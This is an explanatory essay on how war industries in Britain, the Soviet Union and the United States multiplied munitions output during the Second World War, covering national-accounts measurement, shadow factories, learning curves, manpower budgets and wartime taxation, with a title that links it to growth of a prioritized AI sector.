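# How fast war industries grew in the Second World War, and what that says about a prioritized AI or military sector

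## How one industry can multiply while the economy as a whole does not

During the Second World War, the governments of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States mobilized their economies by shifting labour, materials, factories and spending from civilian to military uses. Within two to four years, each country multiplied its output of munitions (weapons and military equipment of all kinds, from rifle ammunition to aircraft and ships). Total output never came close to keeping pace. Writers on rearmament and artificial intelligence now cite this as evidence of how fast a favoured industry can grow.

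Britain roughly tripled its munitions output between 1940 and 1943, while its economy as a whole grew by 14 per cent. The Soviet Union more than tripled the output of its defence industry between 1940 and 1942, while its economy as a whole shrank by a third. The United States made about twenty-eight times as many munitions in 1944 as in 1940, while its economy as a whole grew by 59 per cent.

The economic historian Mark Harrison compiled the series for total output in *The economics of World War II* (1998). The figure for Soviet defence industry comes from his chapter in that volume, *The Soviet Union*. The British and American munitions figures come from estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former official of the US War Production Board, who in 1946 valued every country's weapons at 1944 American prices. Harrison reprints these estimates in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988).

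Britain's economy grew slowly during the war, and the Soviet Union's did worse. But in the United States, measured output grew by about 12 per cent a year for four years, although economists still dispute how much of that growth was real.

### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. "Final" means that a tank is counted but the steel inside it is not counted separately. Tanks, loaves and haircuts have no common unit except price, so statisticians multiply each quantity by a price and add up the results. GDP at current prices uses each year's own prices. Real GDP, or GDP at constant prices, uses the prices of one chosen base year throughout, so it changes only when quantities change. If a country bakes the same number of loaves in two successive years and the price of bread doubles, bread's contribution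 to GDP at current prices doubles, while its contribution to real GDP stays the same.

A country's real GDP is the upper limit on what it can produce for a war from its own resources. Harrison warns that his international comparisons are "indicative, but not precise", because they require valuing every country's output in one set of prices.

The defence burden is military spending as a share of national income, and it can also be measured in two ways. At current prices, it measures the cost of the war relative to everything else that year, when military goods may have become cheaper and civilian goods more expensive. At constant prices, it measures how far the physical mix of output has shifted between military and civilian goods. The choice makes little difference for the United States. Harrison gives a burden of 42 per cent for 1944 at current prices and 45 per cent at constant prices.

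The choice of denominator can matter just as much. In *Design for total war* (1968), the historian Berenice Carroll put the British war effort at 64 per cent of national income by 1942, against an American peak of 42 per cent, and the gap became widely accepted. Harrison's 1988 article traced much of it to mismatched definitions. Carroll had divided British war spending by net national product, which excludes depreciation and, in the version she used, indirect taxes. She had divided American war spending by gross national product, which is close to GDP and includes both items. Together they made up more than a fifth of American GNP.

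### The arithmetic of shares

A single identity connects the growth of one sector to the growth of the whole. Call the ratio of new output to old output a growth factor, so that a doubling has a factor of 2 and a fall of a quarter has a factor of 0.75. Then, at constant prices:

total growth factor = (sector's starting share × sector's growth factor) + (rest's share × rest's growth factor)

If war industry makes up 5 per cent of a hypothetical country's output, and it grows eightfold while all other output falls by 25 per cent, GDP rises by only 11 per cent. With initial output set to 1, the war sector now produces 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 and the rest produces 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, for a total of 1.1125. The war share of output rises from 5 per cent to 0.40 ÷ 1.1125, or 36 per cent, a shift that GDP alone doesn't show.

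Suppose mass production has meanwhile halved the price of weapons, while other prices have not changed. The quantities are the same as before, but the war sector's output is worth half as much at current prices, so its share drops to about 22 per cent.

| | Before | After, at the old prices | After, with weapons at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| War sector | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Everything else | 95 | 71.25 | 71.25 |
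| Total | 100 | 111.25 | 91.25 |
| War share | 5% | 36% | 22% |

The choice of base year can even determine whether an economy appears to have grown or shrunk. At the new prices, the prewar economy would have been worth 97.5 (2.5 of weapons and 95 of everything else), and the wartime economy is worth 91.25. Output therefore grew by 11 per cent at the old prices and fell by 6 per cent at the new ones, and both figures are correct. Economists call this dependence on the base year the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose prices fall most, so early-year prices give them a heavy weight and make growth look faster.

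Something like the invented case happened in the Soviet Union, where officials put the defence share for 1942 at 38 per cent at current prices and 57 per cent at prewar prices, according to Harrison's Soviet chapter. In a preliminary paper, *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944* (1989), Harrison obtained a defence burden of 101 per cent of national income for 1943 at 1937 prices and one of under 30 per cent for 1944 at current prices, and he rejected both. The 1937 prices for weapons dated from before mass production, when weapons were expensive. The wartime prices included those of the free food markets, where people had too much money for the little food on sale, so high prices were a poor guide to what the food had cost to grow. His reworked estimate of 1998, at prewar prices, peaks at 61 per cent.

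How many times over an industry can grow also depends heavily on how small it is at the start. An industry that grows eightfold from 1 per cent of output needs extra resources equal to 7 per cent of the original economy, while one that starts at 20 per cent would need more than the entire original economy.

### Where a sector's growth comes from

The identity records how much a sector grew and is silent on how. There are four sources, and each has its own limit.

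The source of growth that takes least from the rest of the economy is slack, meaning idle workers and plant. Rearmament in Germany began this way. Between 1932 and 1938 German national product rose by almost three times as much as military spending did, according to data that Harrison's 1988 article cites, so the country could rearm and consume more at once. Britain and the United States also entered the war with spare capacity. The Soviet Union did not. Its labour force was already more than fully employed by the late 1930s, and faster rearmament had to come out of household consumption. Once idle workers have jobs, war industries can add workers only by taking them from other employers.

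At that point the war sector grows on resources taken from other uses. Governments ration consumer goods, draft or direct labour, and order the conversion of civilian factories to war production. Harrison estimates that growth in national income covered about two-thirds of the rise in domestically financed war spending in the United States and just over half in Britain. The rest came from other uses of income. The transfers were quick. Britain's largest two-year shift from civilian to military uses was 38 per cent of national product, from 1939 to 1941, and the American maximum was 31 or 32 per cent, from 1941 to 1943.

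One form of transfer is easy to overlook because it doesn't cut anyone's rations at the time. A country can stop repairing houses, let railway track and machinery wear out, empty its warehouses or sell its foreign assets. Economists call this disinvestment. Output that would have gone into upkeep becomes available for the war, and the country bears the loss later.

Transfers stop when the civilian economy is down to what the war needs. Soldiers and munitions workers eat, travel and burn coal, and the factories that supply them draw on mines, power stations and farms. Harrison puts the greatest effort Britain could sustain at roughly one worker in the defence industries for each soldier, with two more workers in the civilian economy to feed, clothe and supply them both. A richer country can transfer more before it reaches this limit, because it starts with a larger surplus over subsistence.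 Around 1940, 57 per cent of Soviet workers were in agriculture, compared with only 6 per cent of British workers. Output per worker on Soviet farms was a third of the level elsewhere, so millions of farm workers were unavailable to the army and the factories however urgent the need. Disinvestment is limited even more strictly, because a warehouse can be emptied only once and a locomotive without maintenance eventually stops running.

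Foreign supply is the third source. Imported weapons equip an army without being part of domestic output, while imported food, steel or machine tools release domestic workers for munitions. The most important wartime channel was Lend-Lease, an American programme begun in March 1941 that supplied allies with goods without immediate payment. It complicates measuring the defence burden, because an American tank in British hands counts as war spending by both countries. Harrison therefore calculates the burden in two ways, counting either all the resources a country used for war or only those it financed at home. For Britain in 1941, these give 55 and 41 per cent of national income respectively.

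The two measures also reverse the ranking that Carroll's figures suggested. At the peak, Britain used resources equal to 57 per cent of its income for the war, compared with 47 per cent for the United States. But the United States financed more, at 53 to 54 per cent of its income compared with 47 per cent for Britain.

Imports last only as long as some other country has goods to spare and ships to carry them. Britain and the Soviet Union could draw on foreign supply because the United States, with idle capacity and no fighting on its mainland, produced a surplus. A coalition as a whole cannot add to its supply through Lend-Lease among its members.

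The last source is higher productivity. The simplest measure is output per worker, while total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In war industry, much of the gain came from standard designs, interchangeable parts and long production runs. Engineers describe part of it with a learning curve, which shows how labour or cost per unit falls as more units are made. Harrison estimates that value added per worker in the Soviet defence industry trebled between 1940 and 1944, while its workforce grew by less than half.

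Unlike the other sources, productivity growth does not use up a stock. It can slow down, and a design change can set it back, but the knowledge of how to build an aircraft in fewer hours remains after the aircraft is delivered. Higher productivity also eases the strain on everything else, as a second invented case shows.

Suppose a country has 100 workers, 5 of them in war industry, 10 idle and 85 in civilian industry, and wants an eightfold rise in war output. If output per war worker stays the same, war industry needs 40 workers, or 35 more than it has. Ten can come from the idle and the other 25 must come from civilian industry, which loses 29 per cent of its workforce. If output per war worker doubles, war industry needs only 20 workers, and civilian industry loses 5. If war industry starts at 5 per cent of total output and civilian productivity does not change, total output rises by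 7 per cent in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. A forecaster can therefore learn very little from a sector's growth alone about how much of it came from idle workers, other industries or higher productivity, and needs to know this to judge how long the growth can last.

### The Baumol effect

GDP can grow slowly even when some industries rapidly become more productive, which economists call the Baumol effect, after the American economist William Baumol. A factory may need half as many hours to make a radio as it did ten years ago, while a string quartet still needs four players for the same half hour. Wages in the two occupations rise roughly together, since musicians could otherwise leave for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive relative to radios. If people do not buy enough extra radios to make up for the lower price, a growing share of their spending goes to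 activities where productivity rises slowly, and the economy's measured growth drifts towards the rate of those activities.

A sector's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by the growth of its physical output. A sector that takes 10 per cent of spending and raises its physical output by 20 per cent in a year therefore adds about 2 percentage points. If its price later falls so far that it takes only 2 per cent of spending, the same 20 per cent rise adds 0.4 of a point. Its contribution shrinks even though its physical growth has not slowed, especially where statisticians update their price weights often.

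When prices are falling, an index built directly on spending at current prices understates growth even more. The official Soviet index of wartime munitions output seems to have been of this kind. Harrison (1989) found in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944* that it grossly understated the growth in the volume of weapons, because weapon prices were falling fast.

War changes one step in Baumol's argument. As a product gets cheaper, its share of the economy falls only if buyers don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, and a government fighting for survival buys all the weapons it can get. In the table's invented country, the price of weapons halves and the war share still climbs from 5 to 22 per cent. Because weapons became cheaper, the share rose less than the quantity, so a share measured at current prices understates the growth in physical output.

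## Rearmament and factory building before the surge, 1935 to 1940

New weapons factories need buildings, machine tools and trained managers, which take years to assemble. The British and Soviet governments began building them well before they were at war, while foreign money paid for some of the first new capacity in the United States. Industries that seem to have multiplied their output in two or three years had often been preparing for longer, which matters to anyone using wartime growth rates as a guide.

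### Britain's shadow factories

The British aircraft industry was small when rearmament began. Hornby (1958), in *Factories and Plant*, a volume of the British official history, puts its workforce at little more than 30,000 in 1930. Including suppliers, it was still under 60,000 in 1936 but over 1.5 million by 1944. Officials at the Air Ministry, which ran the Royal Air Force, had decided by 1927 that the existing firms could not meet the needs of a major war. They planned to add a "shadow" industry of firms from other trades.

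A budget decision led the ministry to put the plan into effect earlier than it had intended. In 1936 the government adopted an expansion programme called Scheme F, with a deadline of 31 March 1939. The historian Sebastian Ritchie recounts in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* that officials brought £12 million of spending forward to meet that date without working out whether anyone could make the aircraft. The new budget implied nearly 4,000 aircraft a year. The ministry's senior official doubted that the existing industry could reach that rate, so the ministry turned to the car manufacturers.

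Private firms did not want to pay for factories that might stand idle once the emergency passed. According to *Democracy at a disadvantage?* (Forbes, 2014), Britain and Germany both responded at about the same time by having the state pay for and own the factories while private companies ran them. In Britain the car firms received a management fee.

The most important of the early factories made the Mercury, the Bristol Aeroplane Company's engine for the Blenheim bomber. Bristol and the car firms divided the engine into groups of parts, each needing about 700 hours of work. Austin made crankshafts, Standard made cylinders, Rover made connecting rods and pistons, Daimler made crankcases, and Humber, part of the Rootes group, made the blower, which forces air into the engine. Austin and Bristol assembled the finished engines. The arrangement saved on tools, which were scarce, but the slowest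 firm limited the output of finished engines, and a bomb on one factory could stop the rest. Air Ministry officials raised both objections but accepted the arrangement because they were short of time.

Bristol supplied drawings, manuals and training, and the new factories copied its methods almost completely. Sir Herbert Austin, who chaired the group, thought that specialized machines would raise output, but the ministry had placed firm orders for only 1,500 complete engines, too few to justify the cost. The firms instead chose general-purpose machines that could still be used if the design changed.

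The Secretary of State for Air wrote to the car firms on 24 March 1936, and in November the ministry authorized production of 2,000 Mercury engines, a quarter of them as spare parts. Drawings arrived late, and in February 1937 Humber had received 210 of the 3,000 tool drawings it needed. The firms together delivered 42 engines in June 1938 and 96 in September, and all of them reached the planned rate in October. They were delivering about 340 engines a month by June 1939 and 747 a month by June 1940.

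New factories could only build existing designs, which aged while the factories were under construction. Austin, for example, ran a shadow factory for the Battle, a light bomber that was obsolete by the time production started in 1938. Planners had expected car-engine lines to be able to make aircraft engines once a few machines were replaced, but Forbes reports that by 1938 they knew this would need fundamentally different plant. The car industry mainly contributed its managers, engineers and the skilled workforce around Coventry and Birmingham.

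After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Air Ministry stopped planning for an air force of a fixed size and began planning to sustain production through a long war. Its "War Potential" programme aimed at capacity for 2,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1941.

| Begun | Managing firms | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Austin, Daimler, Humber, Rover, Standard, with Bristol | Mercury engines |
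| 1936 | Austin; Rootes | Battle and Blenheim bombers |
| 1938 | Nuffield (the Morris car group) | Spitfire fighters, 240 a month planned |
| From 1938 | Vickers-Armstrong, two plants | Wellington bombers |
| From 1938 | English Electric; Metropolitan-Vickers | Heavy bombers |
| 1939 | Daimler, Rootes, Rover, Standard | Bristol Hercules engines |
| 1939 | Ford | Rolls-Royce Merlin engines |

The four firms making the Hercules engine worked in two pairs. Each pair made complete engines, so that one air raid could not stop production. The state also began to pay for new factories run by the established aircraft firms, and these became the main source of Merlin engines and Lancaster heavy bombers.

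Subcontracting was cheaper than building new factories. Rolls-Royce lent machine tools to outside engineering firms and calculated that for each machine it lent, the subcontractors used more than ten of their own to make its parts. From 1938 the ministry encouraged airframe firms to subcontract 35 per cent of their working hours, partly because labour was short. In August 1938 the aircraft workforce was growing by 6 per cent a month, fast enough to double in a year, but Ernest Lemon, who directed production at the ministry, considered that far too slow.

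The planners made two large mistakes. Hornby writes that in the spring of 1939 they still did not understand how much light alloy the new metal aircraft would need, and much of that industry had to expand during the war. They had also counted on a second shift to double each factory's output, which was their least successful expansion policy.

Forbes concludes that democratic constraints, such as long negotiations with firms and disputes over sites, left Britain at a disadvantage against Germany. But he also reports that Britain was making more tanks and aircraft than Germany by 1939, which is a strong objection to his conclusion.

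### The Soviet build-up

The Soviet Union prepared on a larger scale. Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, writes that its rearmament began before Hitler came to power and accelerated in the mid-1930s. In his chapter on the Soviet war economy, Harrison estimates that defence took 17 per cent of GNP in 1940, at constant prewar prices, compared with 2 per cent in the United States. Soviet defence industry produced about 2.5 times as much in 1940 as in 1937, a rise of some 35 per cent a year, while GNP rose by a fifth over the whole period. The country was probably the world's largest arms producer in the late 1930s, but Germany, Britain and the United States had caught up by 1940.

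Specialized defence plants accounted for only about 4 per cent of GNP in 1940 and employed 1.8 million of the country's nearly 14 million industrial workers. Most of the defence burden was the cost of the armed forces and the food, fuel, steel and transport that they and the weapons factories used. Because the plants were such a small share of the economy, their output could still multiply several times over.

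The Soviet government also drew up plans to switch civilian factories to munitions if war broke out, and many of these factories learned the requirements of defence work in peacetime. The state already allocated industrial goods and food centrally, so it could enforce its priorities without first creating a new system. Households bore part of the burden, and by 1940 their consumption per head had fallen below its prewar peak.

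Harrison thinks the preparations were "far from optimal". Officials often sacrificed quality for numbers and quick results. Most defence plants stood in the west and south of European Russia, within reach of a German advance, and Soviet leaders refused to consider that an invasion might get that far. He still credits the speed of the response in 1941 partly to the prewar effort, along with national feeling and the leaders' improvisation.

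### Foreign money in American plants

American preparation before 1939 consisted mostly of written plans. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* describes a series that army officers, later joined by the navy, wrote between the wars. By 1940 planners had surveyed 30,000 firms that supplied 70,000 items. The plans started from a "Mobilization Day" that the officers equated with a declaration of war, so the plans made no provision for gradual rearmament. The planners also failed to foresee that the United States would have to help arm its allies. The government never used the last plan, an 18-page document that appeared after Germany invaded Poland.

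In 1936, Army supply staff estimated that they could feed, transport and shelter the forces mobilized in the first 30 days of a war, but could not supply them with enough aircraft, tanks, anti-aircraft guns or radios.

France and Britain placed large orders before the American government did. American law barred arms sales to countries at war until November 1939, when Congress allowed them on "cash and carry" terms, which required foreign buyers to pay cash and collect the goods in their own ships. The buyers found few factories able to fill their orders. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces, American firms made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military, and the industry still relied on handwork. A government that wanted many aircraft or engines therefore had to pay for floor space and machine tools first,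 and Harrison notes that British dollars went into investment for this reason.

The foreign buyers thus took on a risk that American manufacturers had little reason to take, and the plant remained in the United States. Harrison gives no sum, so the size of this head start is uncertain. Britain could keep paying only as long as it had dollars, until Lend-Lease removed that limit in March 1941. By then the American government was also paying for factories, through agencies such as the Defense Plant Corporation. The American economy still had plenty of slack, with 5 million people unemployed at the end of 1941.

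### Wright's learning curve

A factory's output also depends on how many units its workers have already made. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, put this into a formula in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). His data were peacetime records of what aircraft had cost to build, broken down into components such as labour, which he plotted against the number built. The points fell along a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. When he plotted them on logarithmic scales they lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

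unit cost = a × N^b

Here a is the cost of the first unit, N is a unit's place in the sequence, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. On an 80 per cent curve, each doubling of N cuts the unit cost to 80 per cent of its previous level, so 2^b = 0.8 and b = log 0.8 ÷ log 2 = −0.322. The RAND study *An Airframe Production Function* also calls this the "Minus One-third Curve" because b is close to −1/3.

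If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the later ones take:

| Aircraft | Hours |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 80,000 |
| 4th | 64,000 |
| 10th | 47,700 |
| 100th | 22,700 |
| 1,000th | 10,800 |

The thousandth aircraft takes 1,000^−0.322, or 10.8 per cent, of the hours of the first, and the average for all thousand is about 15,900 hours. The same workforce would finish aircraft about nine times as fast at the end of the run as at the beginning. Most of the saving comes early, since the second aircraft takes 20,000 fewer hours than the first, while the thousandth takes only about 2,700 fewer than the five-hundredth. An industry with little production behind it can therefore double its experience many more times during a war than an established one can.

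The result depends heavily on the slope, which varies between firms and between models. On an 85 per cent curve, the thousandth aircraft would take 19,800 hours, nearly twice as many. A planner who used the wrong curve could misjudge the workforce needed by half.

The cost of the Mercury engine followed this pattern in the shadow factories. Ritchie gives the average cost of the shadow group's first three batches of 500 engines as £1,915, £1,306 and £1,197. An 85 per cent curve starting from the first batch predicts an average of £1,480 for all 1,500 engines, and the actual average was £1,473. Bristol had made Mercuries for longer, and its cost barely changed between two large batches, at £1,496 and £1,486. This is only one engine and three batches, and the shadow factories moved towards assembly-line methods as their monthly output grew, so experience may not have been the only cause of the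 fall in cost. Economists have since tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the other changes.

### From order to output

The first shadow scheme is a fairly well-dated example of the delay between ordering a plant and getting output from it. The Mercury group took 19 months from the ministry's order of November 1936 to its first substantial month of deliveries, and 23 months to reach the planned rate. Counting from the letter to the car firms adds eight months. Output reached 747 engines a month more than three and a half years after the order.

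A determined government could probably have gone faster. Late drawings caused part of the delay, and in early 1938 an Air Ministry official advised the factories to slow down because the next orders had not been approved. But the factories had an experienced firm to copy and a design that was nearly ready, which later schemes often lacked. About two years from order to planned output is a reasonable estimate for a new aircraft-engine plant in peacetime, and the War Potential programme allowed more than three years for a whole industry. If American plants took as long as the Mercury group, those that the Allies paid for after November 1939 would have reached full output around the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

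Planners' expectations in 1940 depended on how long they had been preparing. British planners were working towards 2,000 aircraft a month. Britain had built 2,500 a month in 1918, when aircraft were much simpler. Hornby finds that British aircraft requirements at the outbreak of war were already very close to the final wartime figure, closer than in any other munitions programme. Soviet planners expected to supply a war from plants that the enemy would not reach. President Franklin Roosevelt called in May 1940 for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, almost four times that year's output. American factories built more than 96,000 in 1944.

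The two-year delay helps explain the timing of the British surge. British munitions output rose fourfold in the first 18 months of the war, according to *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom* (Harrison, 1989). At the Mercury group's pace, a new engine factory ordered on the day war broke out would have delivered a few dozen engines at most by then.

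## Britain from 1939 to 1944, war production and the cut in civilian consumption

Britain's real GDP rose by about a quarter between 1939 and 1943. Military spending rose much faster, from 15 per cent of national expenditure at current prices in 1939 to 53 per cent in 1941, and its share stayed near that level until 1944. The government made this shift by allocating imports, steel and workers, and by preventing households from spending all they earned. Broadberry and Howlett (2014), in *Lessons Learned?*, argue that it acted quickly because officials had studied the slow, piecemeal controls of the First World War and drafted better ones during the 1930s.

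The table combines Broadberry and Howlett's series for GDP and steel with Harrison's for military spending and weapons.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP (1938 = 100) | 101 | 111 | 121 | 124 | 127 | 122 |
| Military spending, % of national expenditure, current prices | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Combat aircraft, thousands | 1.3 (Sept–Dec) | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
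| Tanks and self-propelled guns, thousands | 0.3 (Sept–Dec) | 1.4 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Steel, million tons | 13.2 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 12.1 |

Two-thirds of the rise in combat aircraft output after 1940 came after the military share of spending had levelled off. Part of the explanation lies within the war sector, where tank output fell after 1942 while aircraft output kept growing. The number of aircraft also understates the growth, because heavy bombers made up more of the total each year. Britain built about 20,000 aircraft of all types in 1941, with an average structure weight of 4,342 pounds, and 26,461 in 1944, with an average of 7,880 pounds. The number rose by a third, while the total structure weight rose to 2.4 times its 1941 level.

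Steel output did not grow, so the steel for the extra weapons came from civilian users and from the United States. British firms made fewer than 20,000 machine tools in 1935 and nearly 100,000 in 1942. Imports from the United States covered part of the shortfall in the early years, with more than 33,000 machine tools arriving in 1940.

### From financial to physical controls

For the first eight months of the war the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, set the limits on the war effort. Britain needed dollars to buy American weapons and machine tools, so the government pressed firms to export, which occupied workers and factories that could have produced for the war directly. After Winston Churchill became Prime Minister in May 1940, committees of his War Cabinet took over from the Treasury and allocated materials, labour and other physical resources, and money became a secondary concern.

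The government already had most of the legal powers it needed, because Parliament had passed an Emergency Powers Act on 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war. Importers needed licences, and the government restricted dealings in foreign currency. These controls held the pound at $4.03 despite a large trade deficit and let officials refuse imports that the war effort did not need.

The allocation of steel shows how the system worked inside the country. Each government order, and each licensed private order, carried a right to the steel it required. The manufacturer received this right as a document called an M form and exchanged it for steel at a steelworks. Officials chose between buyers when they issued the forms, whereas in peacetime a higher price would have driven out the buyers who needed steel least. The system failed whenever officials issued forms for more steel than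 existed, which people at the time called "coupon inflation".

Workers were harder to allocate than steel, because many had families and did not want to move to another town. An amended Emergency Powers Act of May 1940 allowed the Minister of Labour, the trade union leader Ernest Bevin, to direct anyone to any job and to fix the pay. *British War Economy* (Hancock and Gowing, 1949), a volume of the official history, describes how slowly he used this power. In June 1940 he made engineering and building firms hire only through the state employment exchanges, which stopped the most obvious forms of poaching. In August he required men with engineering skills to register, so that officials could find those whose skills were not being used.

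The main orders followed in March 1941. Under the Essential Work Order, workers in a listed firm needed an official's permission to quit, and the firm needed permission to dismiss them, except for serious misconduct. In return, the firm had to offer satisfactory conditions and pay a guaranteed weekly wage even when it had no work to give. By the end of 1941 the scheme covered 29,000 undertakings with nearly six million workers. A second order required women aged 20 and 21 and men aged 41 to 43 to register, and other ages later. Officials then interviewed those who seemed free to move to war work.

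Hancock and Gowing find that most people who went into war industry between mid-1940 and mid-1941 did so voluntarily. In those twelve months the armed forces, munitions, civil defence and other essential services gained 2,056,000 people. The unemployed supplied 447,000 of them, only about a fifth, even though Britain had begun the war with high unemployment. Less essential industries, such as textiles, building and shops, supplied 953,000. The other 656,000 came from outside the labour force, and more than half a million of these were women.

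Officials had hoped to recruit more women without paid jobs. Only 6½ million of Britain's 17¼ million women and girls aged 14 to 64 were in paid work, but interviews showed that most of the rest were already running households for other people. The Ministry of Labour then turned to women in less essential jobs. When it interviewed them without telling their employers, the employers protested so strongly that it had to suspend most of the interviews.

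### The aircraft priority of 1940

In May 1940, as Germany was defeating France, the War Cabinet decided to give priority to weapons that the forces could use within three months. It also called for every possible step to speed up the production of fighters, bombers and anti-aircraft equipment. That summer a committee of ministers called the Production Council turned these decisions into a ranking with three classes. Class 1(a) came before everything else, class 1(b) came next, and class 2 covered other vital equipment that factories could complete by 1 September.

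Local officials who placed workers in jobs had to follow the ranking. While any class 1(a) firm still had vacancies, they had no legal power to weigh its needs against those of a lower-ranked firm. Suppose an aircraft factory in class 1(a) wanted a tenth skilled toolmaker, and a lower-ranked gun factory could not open without its first. An official with only one toolmaker to place had to send the toolmaker to the aircraft factory.

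Aircraft firms also had less reason to use skilled workers sparingly. The official remedy for the shortage of skilled workers was "dilution", dividing skilled jobs into simpler tasks so that three skilled men, with helpers, could do the work of four. The Ministry of Labour could not force dilution or training on aircraft firms while they held first priority. At the end of 1940, new ordnance factories, which made guns and ammunition, and some new aircraft-engine factories stood partly idle. The Minister of Supply, responsible for the army's weapons, said in January 1941 that some plants could not begin training beginners because they had no core of skilled men.

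Lord Beaverbrook, the newspaper owner who ran the Ministry of Aircraft Production, conceded that his methods wasted labour but maintained that they produced aircraft. Bevin had to find workers for guns, shells and ships as well as aircraft, and he could see skilled men standing idle in aircraft factories. Both men's cases are hard to test. British factories built 8,600 combat aircraft in 1940, but some of that output came from shadow factories the Air Ministry had ordered years earlier. The army's programmes were short of machine tools, special steels and forgings as well as skilled workers, so the priority given to aircraft can explain only part of their delay.

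The ranking was probably defensible for a few months, while the government did not know whether Britain would still be fighting at the end of the year. It could not work for longer because it gave officials no way to judge how much of a scarce resource each programme should have. In September 1940 the War Cabinet decided to share out labour, materials and factory space in proportion to approved programmes. Beaverbrook was still insisting on his priority in January 1941, until Churchill issued a minute reducing the list to a guide. By the end of that year officials granted priority only to individual factories.

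### Manpower budgets

To share resources between programmes, planners needed a common unit, and labour was the obvious choice because every activity used it. A manpower budget listed how many more people each armed service and industry wanted over a period. Planners compared the total with the number likely to be available and cut the claims until they fitted.

The first attempt came too early to have much effect. A committee under William Beveridge, an economist and former civil servant, calculated in late 1940 that the armed forces, civil defence and munitions industries would need 3.3 million people on top of the 6.5 million they already had. The committee's main report never reached the War Cabinet. Labour in general was not yet the tightest constraint, and the committee had accepted unreliable claims from the armed services and supply ministries. The Ministry of Aircraft Production,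 for example, deliberately set targets higher than its factories could meet.

The first firm limit applied to the army. Ministers had approved a field army of 55 divisions without realizing that the War Office was allowing 42,000 men for each division, including its share of supply and support units. In early 1941 the army at home had 1.8 million men, of whom only 735,000 were in fighting formations. Churchill responded in March by fixing the army's size at about two million and telling the generals to find any further fighting troops from the men they already had.

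By late 1942 the claims had outrun the supply altogether. The forces and their suppliers asked for 2.7 million people for the eighteen months to December 1943. Officials could find only 1.6 million. Hancock and Gowing give the settlement that Churchill proposed and the War Cabinet broadly accepted:

| Thousands of people, July 1942 to December 1943 | Asked for | Cut | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and shipbuilding | 509 | 75 | 434 |
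| Army and Ministry of Supply | 957 | 606 | 351 |
| Royal Air Force and Ministry of Aircraft Production | 1,075 | 325 | 750 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| Other | 135 | 19 | 116 |
| Total | 2,676 | 1,100 | 1,576 |

The allocations of people in the table reflect strategy. The army and its suppliers bore more than half of the cuts. Aircraft and their crews received nearly half of everyone available, and the navy lost little because ministers feared German submarines most. Each service then had to fit its plans to its share. If the army wanted more soldiers, it could ask the Ministry of Supply for fewer guns.

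Civilian living standards also limited the budget. Officials first thought they could take 900,000 more workers from the less essential industries, but they settled on half a million because the larger number would have reduced civilian standards further than they could recommend. Laundries and potteries were already in severe difficulty, and some "less essential" trades, such as cotton spinning and leather, worked partly for the forces. Churchill thought further strain would damage people's health and efficiency, so he preferred to cut the demands of the armed forces.

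The budgets were based on rough forecasts, and the ministries often exaggerated their needs. By mid-1943 ministers had concluded that the Ministry of Aircraft Production could meet its programme with 259,000 extra workers, about half of the 503,000 they had originally allowed it. The final figure was 307,000. The Ministry of Labour met its totals for the armed forces almost exactly, finding 1,161,000 recruits against an allocation of 1,160,000. It did less well with essential civilian industries, where the government did not place the contracts and so had less control.

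In the summer of 1943 Britain reached the limit of its labour supply, as new recruits to the workforce no longer made up for those who left it. The services and industries asked for 1.19 million more people for 1944, but officials expected the total number available to fall by 150,000. The War Cabinet then assumed in its plans that Germany would be defeated by the end of 1944, which let it cut orders for weapons that would arrive too late. Hancock and Gowing conclude that by this time the manpower budgets did more than any other instrument to determine the balance of the economy, from the number of heavy bombers to the size of the clothing ration.

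In this account, the final limit on Britain's war production was its supply of people, rather than shipping, port capacity or foreign exchange. Money had not been the binding limit since 1940. In the early years Britain ran into several separate shortages that it could overcome with time and organization, but it could not overcome a shortage of people that way.

### Keynes and the inflationary gap

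Workers directed into munitions still earned and spent wages but made nothing that consumers could buy, so households had more money while the supply of civilian goods shrank. The economist John Maynard Keynes addressed this problem in *How to Pay for the War* (1940).

The Treasury traditionally began by asking how much tax people would be willing to pay. Keynes argued that the government should start with national income, work out how much of it the war required, and then set taxes high enough to remove the excess spending, which he called the "inflationary gap".

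Suppose a country earns £100 and devotes half of its output to the war, leaving £50 worth of goods for households. If households pay £25 in tax and save £10, they will try to spend £65, which is £15 more than the goods are worth. If the government does nothing, prices will rise by 30 per cent, so that £65 buys what £50 bought before. Sellers then have £15 more to spend, so prices may rise again. Higher taxes or more saving would close the gap.

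Keynes proposed treating part of the extra tax as compulsory saving, or deferred pay, which the government would return after the war. Households would give up consumption during the war without losing all the money. The repayments would also support demand if a slump followed, as many people expected.

The 1941 budget explicitly used national accounts and the inflationary gap. The government also subsidized basic goods to hold down the cost of living, because rising prices would have led to higher wage claims and then to higher costs. The standard rate of income tax rose from 25 per cent in 1937/38 to 50 per cent in 1941/42. Pay-As-You-Earn, which became law in 1943 and took effect in April 1944, matched the tax that employers deducted from wages to current earnings and helped to bring far more people into the tax system. A tax on profits above a peacetime standard rose from 60 to 100 per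 cent in 1940. Firms evaded some of it, but it raised £482 million in 1943, about a sixth of all revenue.

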